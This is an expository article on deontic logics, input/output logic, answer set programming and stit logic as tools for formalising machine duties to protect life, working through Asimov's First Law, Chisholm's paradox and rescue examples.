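# Deontic logics and event calculi for machine obligations to protect life

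## What a formal duty to protect life has to express

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. The event calculus is a logical theory of events and their effects. Given which events happen and what each kind of event starts or ends, a reasoner can use it to derive what is true at each time. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral constraints into machines. Since about 2005, its researchers have used these tools, alone or combined in a single system, to write down duties such as "do not kill" or "rescue the patient in time" precisely enough for a machine to reason with.

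The best-known duty of this kind is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story. Under this law, a robot "may not injure a human being or, through inaction ..." A robot that stands still beside a drowning child obeys the first half but breaks the second. Asimov wrote that he added the second half because of a satirical couplet by Arthur Hugh Clough: "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive."

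In a 1947 story, Asimov separated the two halves. Robots at a research station keep rushing to rescue people from radiation that humans can safely stand for a while but that destroys robots, so the station orders a batch with only the first half built in. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, notices the flaw. Such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone's head, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, so letting go would injure nobody. The robot could then decide not to catch the weight.

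That scene already contains everything a machine would need spelled out. Someone has to state what ought to be the case, namely that the person underneath stays unhurt, and who must act, because if three robots are standing there, "somebody ought to catch it" leaves each of them free to wait for the others. The machine also needs to be told that letting go starts a fall, and that the fall ends in a death at a certain moment unless a robot catches the weight first. Without those facts, nothing connects "open the gripper" to "a person dies", and a ban on killing rules out none of the robot's actions. Someone also has to specify what the robot knows and intends, because a robot that lets go intending to catch the weight makes exactly the same movement as one that intends to watch it land.

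A formal duty to protect life has to take account of what the agent knows. In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan start with a physician, Uma, whose neighbour Sam is ill. Uma has no obligation to treat him until Sam's daughter tells her he is ill. A hospital, by contrast, cannot plead ignorance if one of its patients is having a heart attack, because it has an obligation to be aware of her condition. In another case, Uma is about to inject a drug without knowing that the patient is allergic to it, and a nurse who knows about both the allergy and the injection has a duty to speak up.

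To make this exact, Pacuit and colleagues separate the global history, everything that has happened, from each agent's local history, the events that agent saw. An agent knows a fact if it holds in every possible global history that would have looked the same to that agent. So the daughter's message gives Uma knowledge only if in no possible history does the daughter send it while Sam is well. If the daughter might be lying, Uma does not know, and a duty that depends on strict knowledge never starts. For such cases, Pacuit and colleagues add a weaker "default" obligation, which rests on justified belief and which later information can override. A machine that learns about patients through sensors will mostly have duties of this weaker sort. Grossi and co-authors (2021) later modelled the same doctor and neighbour example in a logic where new information, or a change in the facts, changes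 what someone ought to do.

### Formulas, proofs and operators

A formula is a string of symbols that follows a fixed grammar and is true or false in any given situation. The simplest formulas use letters to stand for sentences and join them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). First-order logic adds "for all" (∀), "there is" (∃) and predicates such as *Patient*, so that one formula can cover every patient.

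A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is either a given or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. The most used rule is modus ponens, which allows one to infer Q from P and "if P then Q". If the givens are "if the ventilator stops, the patient dies" and "the ventilator stops", the proof that the patient dies has three lines, and a program can check them without any information about what a ventilator is. Theorem proving is the mechanical search for proofs. The givens about how the world works (what ventilators do, who is in which bed) make up the background theory. To show that a formula does not follow, one finds a counter-model, a situation in which all the givens are true and the formula is false.

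A set of formulas is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Consistency is a safety matter for a robot because, in classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. A robot with an inconsistent code could therefore prove both that it ought to give a drug and that it ought to withhold it.

The last term to define is "modal operator", a phrase such as "it is necessary that", "Uma knows that" or "it ought to be that", which turns one formula into another. The word "not" does this too, but the truth of the formula it produces depends only on the truth of the original, which isn't so for a modal operator. For example, the fact that a patient is alive doesn't determine whether anybody knows it.

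Deontic logic can get by with one such operator, O, for "it is obligatory that". The rest comes by definition:

- p is forbidden when O¬p holds, that is, when not-p is obligatory;
- p is permitted when ¬O¬p holds, that is, when not-p is not obligatory.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), versions of this scheme go back at least to William of Ockham in the fourteenth century. Both halves of the First Law have the same form in this scheme, namely O¬(the robot injures someone) and O¬(the robot lets someone come to harm). They differ only in what is inside the brackets, and O does not help define what it means to injure someone or to let someone come to harm.

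To prove that an action is permitted, a machine has to derive ¬O¬p from its code. Failing to find a ban is not enough. If the code doesn't cover an action, the machine can prove neither that it is permitted nor that it is forbidden. It is an old assumption that everything is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, given the definitions above and the rule that equivalent formulas may replace each other, this amounts to assuming that obligations never conflict. That is a strong assumption for a rescuer who has one ventilator and two patients who need it.

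### Ought is not must

Logicians already had a well-developed logic of necessity, but its operator, □, cannot express a duty such as "the patient must be kept breathing", because □p implies p. A robot with its duty in that form could infer from the duty alone that the patient is breathing, and it would have no reason to check. The same logic holds that whatever is true is possible, so reading "possible" as "permissible" would make everything that happens permissible, including killings.

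Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, uses a stop sign to show the problem with writing a duty as a necessity. Written that way, "the car should stop" means that there is no accessible world in which the car fails to stop. That makes the rule impossible to break, but a car with failed brakes does break it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, identify a second problem. Because □p and ¬p together are a contradiction, from which anything follows, the notation has no useful way to express what an agent should do once it has failed in a duty, which is exactly when instructions matter for a machine that looks after people.

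They also distinguish four sentences that are easy to confuse, no two of which are equivalent. "The car *will* change lanes" can be true because the car hits a slippery patch. "The car *can* change lanes" can be true even if it never does. "The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes" means that the car itself ensures the change. "The car *ought to* change lanes" can be true even if it won't, by choice or because it can't.

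An agent can have an obligation without meeting it. It has the obligation if the logic assigns it one, and meets it if its behaviour complies. The computer check that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built for driving software determines only whether a system has a given obligation. A positive result means that every one of the best actions open to the car guarantees the outcome in question, not that the car will take one of those actions. A robot nurse could therefore pass a similar check for the duty to keep a ventilator running and still switch the ventilator off.

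Engineers make a related distinction between specification, a precise statement of what a system should do, and verification, a demonstration that a model of the system satisfies that statement. Either can fail while the other succeeds. Verification will not protect a patient if the specification omits her case or the model omits something about the real machine.

### From Mally to machine ethics

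The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic*, Karl Menger showed in 1939 that in Mally's system a thing ought to be the case if and only if it is the case, so no death could count as the breach of a duty. Work on deontic logic began in earnest in 1951, when Georg Henrik von Wright modelled obligation on the logic of necessity but left out the principle that what is obligatory is true. Kowalski and Sergot (1986) developed the event calculus for database updates and the understanding of narratives, in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events*. Researchers in machine ethics began using this kind of logic in the 2000s. In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, published working programs that reasoned in a logic of knowledge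 and in a deontic logic, and the next year they and Paul Bello generalised the approach into a method.

### The 2006 method

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots should perform only actions proved permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected.

People begin by choosing an ethical code, in English. The method does not prescribe which one, and it allows mixtures, so a hospital might weigh costs and benefits for painkiller doses but apply strict rules to mercy killing. The code also has to contain particular rulings, such as which medical procedures are obligatory or forbidden in which circumstances. The designers then translate the code into formulas of a chosen logic and add formulas for two sets of non-ethical facts. The first set covers general matters such as time, events,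 actions and agents, including facts such as that "later than" is transitive. The second describes the place where the robot will work, including the hospital's floor plan. The designers load all three sets of formulas, with the logic's rules of inference, into a theorem prover. Bringsjord and colleagues guessed that the total would be no more than four million formulas, which they thought machines could already handle fast enough.

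A robot built this way should satisfy two conditions:

1. It takes only permissible actions.
2. It performs all the relevant actions that are obligatory for it, subject to ties and conflicts among the actions available.

The second condition is needed because a robot that does nothing satisfies the first, since it takes no impermissible action, even if a patient dies as a result. When the prover cannot settle whether an action is allowed, the robot suspends its behaviour and people take over, querying the prover and reasoning about its results. Because people have to follow the proofs, the method uses a style close to the way mathematicians argue, where one supposes something and sees what follows, rather than more mechanical styles that only specialists can read. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate these points with two robots in an intensive care unit.

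Their main argument for the method is that a proof justifies more trust than testing does. A robot can pass every test in a long series and fail the next one, whereas a proof covers every case that its premises cover. This is true, but somebody has to establish the premises, and those about the hospital have to come from inspecting it. If the floor plan is out of date, the robot can go to the wrong room even though the proof is valid.

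The rule for undecided cases, under which the robot stops and asks its overseers, is a sensible default for "do not injure" but a poor one for "do not let harm happen", because a patient can stop breathing while the robot waits. The two conditions also put no time limit on the search for a proof.

### The First Law as a formula

Although they cite Asimov's laws repeatedly, Bringsjord and colleagues never formalised them. They gave the reason in a footnote: the laws need a more expressive deontic logic than the one in their paper. For the First Law alone, they wrote, one would need something like this:

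∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊖ₓ¬p))

The formula means that for every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not obtain. The sign ⊖ₓ stands for "x ought to see to it that". The hospital example needed only named robots and two named actions, whereas this formula generalises over all robots, all humans and all states of affairs, the last of which is the hardest.

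The formula is only a sketch, but it states what ought to be the case and who must act. It represents threatening events with a single predicate, *Injurious*, and someone would still have to supply the medicine and physics needed to define it. It omits knowledge and intention. Read literally, it obliges every robot to prevent every injury to every human being, including injuries the robot has no information about and could not stop. It also merges the two halves of the law, because a robot that stabs someone breaks the same clause as a robot that fails to stop a stabbing on another continent. If an incision counts as injurious, the formula would also oblige robots to prevent surgery.

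Bringsjord and colleagues themselves also note a gap in their two conditions, which describe robots that never do wrong, although the people working alongside those robots sometimes will. A surgeon who has failed to perform a lifesaving operation still ought to tell the patient some things and not others, but describing this situation in the simplest deontic logic produces a contradiction.

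## Why the simplest logic of obligation breaks down, and its repairs

Logicians call the simplest logic of obligation standard deontic logic. It uses the single operator O and has no means of mentioning who acts. To the ordinary logic of "not", "and" and "if" it adds three principles:

- Distribution: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then so ought q.
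- No conflicts: Op → ¬O¬p. If p ought to be the case, then not-p is not obligatory.
- Necessitation: if p is provable, then so is Op.

Bringsjord and colleagues stress that necessitation applies only to formulas already proved, so nobody can use it to infer "the patient ought to be dead" from "the patient is dead".

Logicians explain what these formulas mean with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to any world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in the first world has come about in them. Op is true when p is true in all the acceptable worlds, so Op, unlike □p, can be true while p is false. There is always at least one acceptable world, so Op and O¬p can't conflict by both being true, because p and ¬p would then both have to be true in that world.

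If p → q is provable, necessitation gives O(p → q), and distribution then gives Op → Oq. So whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory. This property, usually called inheritance, causes many of the problems discussed below.

### The surgeon who does not operate

Roderick Chisholm published the best-known problem for this logic in 1963. Bringsjord and colleagues restated it using a hospital example. Let s stand for "Jones performs the lifesaving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient he is going to perform it".

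1. Os. Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O¬t. If Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. Jones doesn't operate.
5. Os → Ot, from line 2 by distribution.
6. Ot, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬t, from line 6 by the no-conflicts principle. This contradicts line 7.

Lines 1 to 4 describe an ordinary lapse. Bringsjord and colleagues were willing to bet that it has happened in some hospital. Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once another obligation has been violated.

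Lines 2 and 3 have different forms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why giving them the same form fails. Whichever line is changed, a real hospital rule becomes a mere consequence of another line. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from line 1 alone, because "if s, then if not s, anything" is a logical truth. But O(¬s → t) then follows from line 1 too, so the rule no longer favours silence over a false promise. If line 2 instead becomes s → Ot, it follows from line 4 alone, because a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true.

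### The wounded man

Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958 does not depend on a violated duty. Suppose a robot ought to bandage a man who has been stabbed. Let b stand for "the robot bandages the man" and w for "the man has a stab wound".

1. O(b ∧ w). The robot ought to bandage the wounded man.
2. (b ∧ w) → w, a logical truth.
3. O((b ∧ w) → w), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. O(b ∧ w) → Ow, from line 3 by distribution.
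5. Ow, from lines 1 and 4. The man ought to have a stab wound.

A robot that worked to bring about whatever ought to be the case could satisfy line 5 by stabbing someone. If its code also contains O¬w, the code is inconsistent.

Some philosophers reply that line 1 should instead state a conditional duty: if the man is wounded, the robot ought to bandage him (w → Ob). This doesn't imply that anyone ought to be wounded. But the reply doesn't resolve James Forrester's paradox of gentle murder (1984), which already uses a conditional duty. Smith ought not to kill Jones (O¬k), but if he does kill him, he ought to kill him gently (k → Og). Smith does kill him, so Og holds. Killing gently is a way of killing, so g → k is provable, and by inheritance Ok holds: Smith ought to kill Jones. That contradicts O¬k. Rules for limiting harm often have this form. For example, a car that can't avoid hitting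 someone ought to hit them as slowly as possible, which entails hitting them.

### Two swimmers and one rescuer

Ann and Ben are drowning, and the only rescuer can reach just one of them in time. Let a stand for "Ann is rescued", b for "Ben is rescued", and ◇ for "it is possible that".

1. Oa.
2. Ob.
3. ¬◇(a ∧ b). The rescuer can't save both.
4. O(a ∧ b), from lines 1 and 2, using necessitation on "if a, then if b, then a and b" and distribution twice.
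5. O(a ∧ b) → ◇(a ∧ b), an instance of "ought implies can".
6. ◇(a ∧ b), from lines 4 and 5. This contradicts line 3.

Standard deontic logic doesn't include "ought implies can", but a designer who doesn't want a robot to have impossible duties will probably add it. The rules then contradict themselves if they require a rescuer to save each of two swimmers when it can save only one. Since everything follows from a contradiction, the rules also imply that both swimmers ought to drown.

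Even without the no-conflicts principle, a single conflict makes everything obligatory, a result logicians call deontic explosion. Suppose one order requires Ann's rescue (Oa) and another forbids it (O¬a). Since ¬a → (a → q) is a logical truth for any q, O¬a gives O(a → q), and together with Oa this gives Oq.

Deontic logicians have long known about these problems, but the people building ethical machines may not. Maranhão, Peterson, Straßer and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* that the paradoxes and conflicts of norms seem to have been overlooked in machine ethics, although they bear directly on whether autonomous ethical machines are possible.

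### Ranking the situations

The oldest repair considered here replaces O with a two-place operator, O(q/p), which means "if p, it ought to be that q". Bengt Hansson's 1969 version ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(q/p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. An unconditional duty is one that holds in the best worlds overall. The deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic of knowledge, intention and duty for machines, also has a two-place obligation operator.

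The surgery case needs four situations, ranked here from best to worst: Jones operates and tells the patient he will; he operates without telling the patient; he does neither; he tells the patient he will operate but doesn't. Under this ranking, all of Chisholm's statements are true together. The best situation overall includes surgery, the best one with surgery includes telling the patient, and the best one without surgery includes not telling. The duties are also independent of one another. For example, swapping the bottom two situations makes only the third duty false, the duty not to tell the patient if Jones won't operate.

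Ranking worlds from best to worst also resolves the case of the wounded man. Nobody is stabbed in the best worlds, but in the best of the worlds where somebody has been stabbed, the robot bandages him. The same approach resolves the gentle murder paradox.

This repair makes conditional duties hard to use. The premises "Jones doesn't operate" and "if he doesn't operate, he ought to stay silent" no longer imply that he ought to stay silent. In the ranking above, the unconditional duty to tell the patient still holds even when Jones leaves without operating. The usual compromise allows the inference only when the condition is settled, for instance when it is physically too late to operate. That seems right for surgeons, who shouldn't be able to escape a duty by planning to neglect it. Allowing the inference without restriction would mean that someone's avoidable decision to kill created a duty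 to kill gently. But a machine using the compromise has to determine when it is too late, and a ranking of worlds alone doesn't represent time.

Hansson's version also fails for the swimmers. Both duties could hold only if both swimmers survived in all the best worlds, and there is no world where both survive. A later variant, due to Lou Goble among others, leaves "only Ann survives" and "only Ben survives" unranked against each other. A duty holds if it is met in some world and in every world at least as good as that one. Both rescue duties then hold, without a duty to save both swimmers, which is impossible. However, separate duties no longer combine. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone with two conflicting appointments also ought to visit Tom, and ought to hand him a letter if they visit him. It no longer follows that they ought to hand Tom the letter, though this has nothing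 to do with the conflict. Adaptive logics try to preserve such conclusions by suspending the principles for combining duties only where duties really conflict.

### Rules with exceptions

Most rules for protecting life have exceptions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a dog, Fido, whom you ought not to kill unless he is attacking a child, in which case you ought to. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but in defeasible logics it can, so the obligation not to kill Fido can lapse when the attack begins.

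The philosopher John Horty used an example from table manners to show that rankings handle exceptions badly. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. In Hansson's ranking, you don't eat with your fingers in the best worlds, but you do in the best worlds where you are served asparagus. So none of the best worlds are ones where you are served asparagus, which implies that you ought not to be served any.

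Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, avoids this by ranking worlds in two ways, by how good they are and by how normal they are. He tests each duty in the most normal worlds where its condition holds, and a general rule doesn't count as broken where a more specific rule overrides it. The ban on eating with fingers then remains as a general rule, the absurd ban on asparagus disappears, and other rules, such as putting a napkin on your lap, still apply when asparagus is served.

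The definition of "overrides" matters a great deal when lives are at stake. For Parent, one rule overrides another if three things are true:

- the two rules demand incompatible things;
- the overriding rule has the more specific condition;
- the overriding rule's condition is compatible with obeying the general rule.

The last clause stops "if you kill, kill gently" from overriding "do not kill", because nobody can both kill and obey the ban on killing. Without the clause, a gentle killer would have broken no rule. The rule about the attacking dog satisfies the clause, since a dog can attack a child without anybody killing the dog.

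Specificity settles only some conflicts, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a parent who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and whose child starts choking. Taking the child to hospital obviously comes first, although that duty isn't a more specific version of the duty to meet the friend. The logic therefore needs somebody to rank the duties by priority. Horty and others have worked on such rankings, while Parent leaves them to future work. If Ann and Ben have equal priority, the ranking doesn't determine which of them to save, and some systems leave such choices to the planner.

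### Norms as rules without truth values

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. It treats a norm as a pair (condition, requirement), not as a formula that could be true or false. Given a set of facts as input, it outputs the requirements of every norm whose condition follows from those facts, along with the logical consequences of those requirements. In some versions, the output is also used as input and can trigger further norms.

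Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, works through Chisholm's original story, in which Jones should help his neighbours. The surgery version has the same structure. The hospital's code consists of three pairs, with ⊤ standing for a condition that always holds:

- (⊤, s): operate.
- (s, t): if you operate, tell the patient.
- (¬s, ¬t): if you don't operate, don't tell the patient that you will.

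The input is ¬s, since Jones doesn't operate. In a version that reuses its output as input, the first pair yields s, which triggers the second pair to yield t. The third pair yields ¬t. The output contains both t and ¬t, so the simple form of the logic fails in the same way as standard deontic logic.

Makinson and van der Torre's constrained form adds a filter. Here the constraint is that the output must be consistent with the fact ¬s. The procedure looks for the largest sets of norms whose output passes:

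1. Any set containing (⊤, s) yields s, which is inconsistent with ¬s. So that norm has to go.
2. The other two norms can stay together. Nothing yields s any more, so (s, t) doesn't fire.
3. The fact ¬s triggers (¬s, ¬t), which yields ¬t. This is consistent with the constraint.
4. There is only one largest set, so the final output is ¬t and whatever follows from it.

Jones ought not to tell the patient that he is going to operate. Unlike the ranking, the procedure produces this correct advice as soon as it is given the facts.

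The same filter gives a sensible answer for the swimmers. Take the norms (⊤, a) and (⊤, b), with the constraint that a and b can't both hold. There are two largest sets, one requiring Ann's rescue and the other Ben's. In the cautious version of the logic, which keeps only what both outputs share, the duty is a ∨ b, to rescue at least one of them. The bolder version keeps everything in either output, so it includes both rescues but not their conjunction.

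Whether the other two paradoxes arise depends largely on how people write the norms. The pair (w, b), "if he is wounded, bandage him", never yields w, but the pair (⊤, b ∧ w) does, because the output includes logical consequences. Writing the norm the second way therefore brings back the Good Samaritan paradox. Similarly, "if you kill, kill gently" yields "kill" once a killing is among the facts, unless the requirement covers only how the killing is done.

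Steen notes that the logic also drops the violated duty from its output, although the duty is in principle still in force. A hospital that wants a record of Jones's failure has to find it some other way. Constrained reasoning is also computationally harder than the problems ordinary logic solvers handle, and Steen reports that it has no known proof theory. That is a difficulty for the 2006 method of Bringsjord and colleagues, which depends on proofs that people can read.

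Steen's program, *rio*, avoids some of this by splitting the work into a series of simpler true-or-false problems for an existing kind of solver. It returns a compact description of all the duties in force, whereas earlier procedures only checked one proposed duty at a time. Steen wants the full set because an agent in a new situation would otherwise have to guess which duties to ask about, and might miss an important one.

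### Duties as constraints in a program

In answer set programming (ASP), people write rules and constraints, and a solver returns the sets of facts that satisfy them. Each set can serve as a possible world. The language has two kinds of "not", one for "p can't be proved" and one for "p can be proved false". *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses both to encode duties. The duty Op becomes a constraint that rejects any world where p can't be proved. The constraint adds no facts to the worlds it checks, so Op still doesn't imply p.

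To allow for violations, Gupta and colleagues let a stated condition switch off a constraint. In their version of Chisholm's story, the fact that Jones doesn't go cancels the duty to go, and the only remaining world is one where he neither goes nor tells. For a man torn between joining the French resistance and looking after his mother, the solver returns two worlds, one for each choice. The swimmers example would give the same kind of result. The encoding avoids both contradiction and explosion, and it runs on existing software.

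Gupta and colleagues call their resolution of the paradoxes simple and elegant. It is simple, but it does not rank the worlds it allows. If the fact that Jones stays at home is left out and the solver chooses, the encoding allows two worlds: one where he goes and tells, and one where he does neither. Their version of gentle murder likewise allows both worlds without a killing and worlds with a gentle one. A machine that treated every allowed world as acceptable could choose to violate its main duty, as long as it met the secondary duty that applies after the violation. Gupta and colleagues cite other work in answer set programming that does rank worlds, using soft constraints.

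They also acknowledge that O(p → q) and p → Oq translate into the same constraint, although the difference between the two was central to Chisholm's problem. Their first treatment of the Good Samaritan doesn't seem to work either, because under their translation rules a duty that "Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him" rules out every world where nobody robs Smith. Their conditional version avoids this.

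One advantage over constrained input/output logic is that the conditions that switch off duties can be named. In a longer example about a borrowed car, the solver outputs "failed to return by noon" and traces it to the borrower's illness. A hospital could record violations and their causes in the same way.

### Can a norm be true?

The choice between these systems reflects a dilemma that Jørgen Jørgensen set out in the 1930s. Logic studies which truths follow from which, and "do not kill" doesn't seem to be true or false, so there should be no logic of norms. Yet "keep all your patients alive" and "Ann is your patient" do seem to imply "keep Ann alive". Makinson takes the first half of the dilemma seriously, writing that people can apply or ignore a norm, but "it makes no sense to describe norms as true or as false".

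One common answer separates a norm from a report about it. When a city authority declares "you may park here for one hour", it creates a permission. A passer-by who says the same words reports that permission, and the report can be true or false. On this view Op means that some code requires p, so standard tools still apply. Input/output logic instead handles norms without assigning them truth values.

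Choosing between a logic that assigns truth values to obligations and one that uses bare rules doesn't always affect what a machine ought to do. Parent proved that a version of his truth-valued system, with Hansson's truth condition and without the normality ranking, yields exactly the same obligations as one form of the rule-based constrained input/output logic, once each general rule has its exceptions written into its condition.

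How a robot stores its obligations affects what happens when the code that imposes them is faulty. Suppose two hospital departments issue contradictory orders. If the robot stores them as truths in standard deontic logic, its beliefs contradict each other, and it can then prove anything, including that the ventilator is running. If it stores them as rules, or as reports that each department requires something, all its beliefs can still be true. It has to resolve the conflict between the orders, but it can still reason about the ventilator.

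The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that bare rules have their own drawback. If an obligation is only the output of a procedure, it is unclear how to put it inside a larger sentence, such as "it is believed that murder is wrong". It is also far from obvious how to combine input/output logic with logics of knowledge and action. That is a serious gap for a robot nurse, because its duties depend on what it knows and on whether it or somebody else has to act.

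## Whose duty it is: logics of agents who see to it that something happens

Suppose a patient's breathing tube slips while a robot and a nurse are both on the ward. In standard deontic logic, "it ought to be that the patient lives" is true when she lives in every ideal world. In some of those worlds the robot saves her, in others the nurse does, and in others the tube slides back by itself. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, so neither the robot nor the nurse can infer from it that they have a duty to save her.

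The English word "ought" can describe either what should happen or what someone should do. *Session 10* (2019), part of a teaching blog from Ruhr University Bochum, uses the example "Albert ought to win the medal". This can mean that Albert deserves the medal after all his training, which demands nothing of him, or that he had better train hard because his team needs the medal. To express the second meaning, a logic needs a way to say that an agent brings something about. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed one in 1988, the operator "sees to it that", or "stit" for short. John Horty built a theory of obligation on it in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*.

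### Moments, histories and choices

In stit logic, moments form a tree in which each moment has one past but may have many futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. *Session 8*, from the same blog, explains why a sentence about the future is true or false only relative to both a moment and a history. "The patient will be alive tonight" is true now relative to a history where somebody refits the tube, and false relative to one where nobody does. A statement is settled (□) at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment, and possible (◇) if it is true on at least one.

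An agent can only rule out some histories, not pick a single one, because other agents and chance also affect what happens. The model therefore treats an action as the set of histories that remain open once the agent has taken it. An agent's available actions divide all the histories through the moment into sets that don't overlap. A choice made now can't separate histories that branch only later. Every combination of simultaneous choices by different agents must also be possible. This rules out an example given in *Session 9*, in which Tim sees to it that he dances with Tom while Tom sees to it that they don't dance.

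The ward has four histories. The numbers say how good each one is, and they come into play below.

| | Nurse comes | Nurse stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot refits the tube** | h1: patient lives, 10 | h2: patient lives, 6 |
| **Robot waits** | h3: patient lives, 8 | h4: patient dies, 0 |

For the robot, refitting is the set {h1, h2} and waiting is {h3, h4}. The plain operator, [α cstit: A], is true on a history if A holds on *every* history in the action that agent α takes there. (The "c" is for the logician Brian Chellas.) On h1 the robot sees to it that the patient lives, because she lives on both h1 and h2. On h3 she lives, but the robot doesn't see to it, because she dies on h4, which is also in the robot's action of waiting. The nurse sees to it on h3, because the patient lives on both histories where the nurse comes.

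The plain operator gives agents too much credit. If the patient is going to survive the night whatever anybody does, every robot in the building "sees to it" that she survives. Horty and Belnap set out a stricter operator in *The deliberative stit* (1995), which also requires that things could have gone otherwise:

[α dstit: A] = [α cstit: A] ∧ ◇¬A

### What an agent ought to do

Putting the "ought" operator in front of the "sees to it that" operator gives "it ought to be that the robot sees to it that the patient lives." The ideal histories are those with the highest value. Horty objects with a gambling case. In the version in *Session 10*, an agent who declines a bet ends up with 5, and one who bets and loses ends up with −20. Winning is the best outcome, so on the ideal history she bets. It follows that she ought to see to it that she bets, whatever the risk. By the same reasoning, a robot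 surgeon ought to try a dangerous operation on a stable patient as long as it could lead to a perfect recovery.

Horty compares whole actions instead:

1. One set of histories is at least as good as another if each history in the first has at least the value of each history in the second.
2. One action dominates another if, for every combination of choices the other agents might make, the histories it leaves open are at least as good. It strictly dominates if the reverse is not also true.
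3. An action is optimal if no available action strictly dominates it.

Writing |A|ₘ for the set of histories through moment m on which A is true, the dominance ought is:

m/h ⊨ ⊙[α cstit: A] if and only if K ⊆ |A|ₘ for every optimal action K of α at m

In words, an agent ought to see to it that something happens if all its optimal actions guarantee it. The ⊖ in the First Law formula stands for the same operator.

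On the ward, refitting gives a better result than waiting whatever the nurse does. If she comes, refitting gives 10 and waiting gives 8. If she stays away, refitting gives 6 and waiting gives 0. The two actions have to be compared separately for each of her choices, because the worst result of refitting (6) is lower than the best result of waiting (8). Refitting is therefore the robot's only optimal action, and since the patient lives on both h1 and h2, the robot ought to see to it that the patient lives. The nurse's options compare in the same way (10 against 6 if the robot refits, and 8 against 0 if it waits), so she has the same duty, and neither of them can use the other as an excuse for waiting.

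This result depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose the robot would get in the nurse's way, so that h1 is worth only 7. Waiting is now better if she comes, and refitting is better if she doesn't. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal. The robot no longer has its duty, because waiting doesn't guarantee that the patient lives. If the robot waits and the nurse stays away, the patient dies and only the nurse has failed in a duty.

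A remote possibility can have the same effect. We can return to the original numbers and add a fifth history, worth 9, on which the robot waits, the nurse stays away and the tube happens to slide back. Refitting without the nurse gives only 6, so refitting no longer dominates. This is true however unlikely the recovery is, because the logic has no probabilities, though later versions add them.

The duty also covers only what the robot can guarantee. If the patient might die even after the robot refits the tube, the robot has no duty to see to it that she lives, though it may still have a duty to see to it that the tube is back in place.

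Case-by-case reasoning is safe only when the agent's action can't influence which case occurs. *Session 10* illustrates this with a student whose two cases are passing and failing. If she passes, slacking is worth 6 and studying 4; if she fails, slacking is worth 2 and studying 0. Slacking is worth more in both cases, but studying makes passing more likely. With an 80% chance of passing after studying and 10% after slacking, studying has the higher expected value, 3.2 against 2.4. A robot that took "the patient survives" and "the patient dies" as its cases could conclude by the same reasoning that it shouldn't treat anyone. Horty's definition avoids this by using only the other agents' simultaneous choices as cases.

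Groups can have duties too. Suppose two robots can each swim to Ann, swim to Ben or stay put. The outcome is worth 10 if they go to different swimmers, 2 if they go to the same one, 1 if only one robot goes and 0 if neither does. (*Session 10* has the same numbers for two friends inviting guests to a party.) Going to either swimmer dominates staying put, but going to one doesn't dominate going to the other. So each robot ought to go to Ann or Ben, but has no duty to go to one in particular. Treated as a single agent whose actions are pairs of choices, the two robots ought to see to it that both swimmers are rescued. But if both swim to Ann, each meets its individual duty while Ben drowns, so someone still has to tell them who goes where.

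### Doing nothing

Asimov's phrase "through inaction" needs a definition of omission, and "the robot doesn't save her" is too broad because it also covers a robot in another city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* distinguishes not doing something from refraining from it, and gives two standard accounts of refraining. Let S stand for [α dstit: the patient lives], or "α saves her".

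- Inaction with ability: ¬S ∧ ◇S. The agent doesn't save her but could.
- Active refraining: [α dstit: ¬S]. The agent sees to it that it doesn't save her.

In stit logic these are equivalent. Whether α saves her is the same on every history within a single action, so an action that doesn't save her guarantees that α doesn't save her. If α could have saved her, that result also wasn't settled in advance, and the deliberative operator requires nothing more.

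Refraining from refraining turns out to be the same as doing. Write R for refraining, that is, ¬S ∧ ◇S.

1. To refrain from refraining is ¬R ∧ ◇R.
2. ◇R says that α refrains on some history through this moment, so ◇S is true there. But ◇S has the same truth value on every history through the moment, so it is true here too.
3. ¬R says that either S is true or ◇S is false. Since ◇S is true, S is true.
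4. Conversely, suppose S is true, so that R is false. The deliberative operator requires a history on which the patient dies. On that history α doesn't save her but could have, so α refrains there, and ◇R is true.

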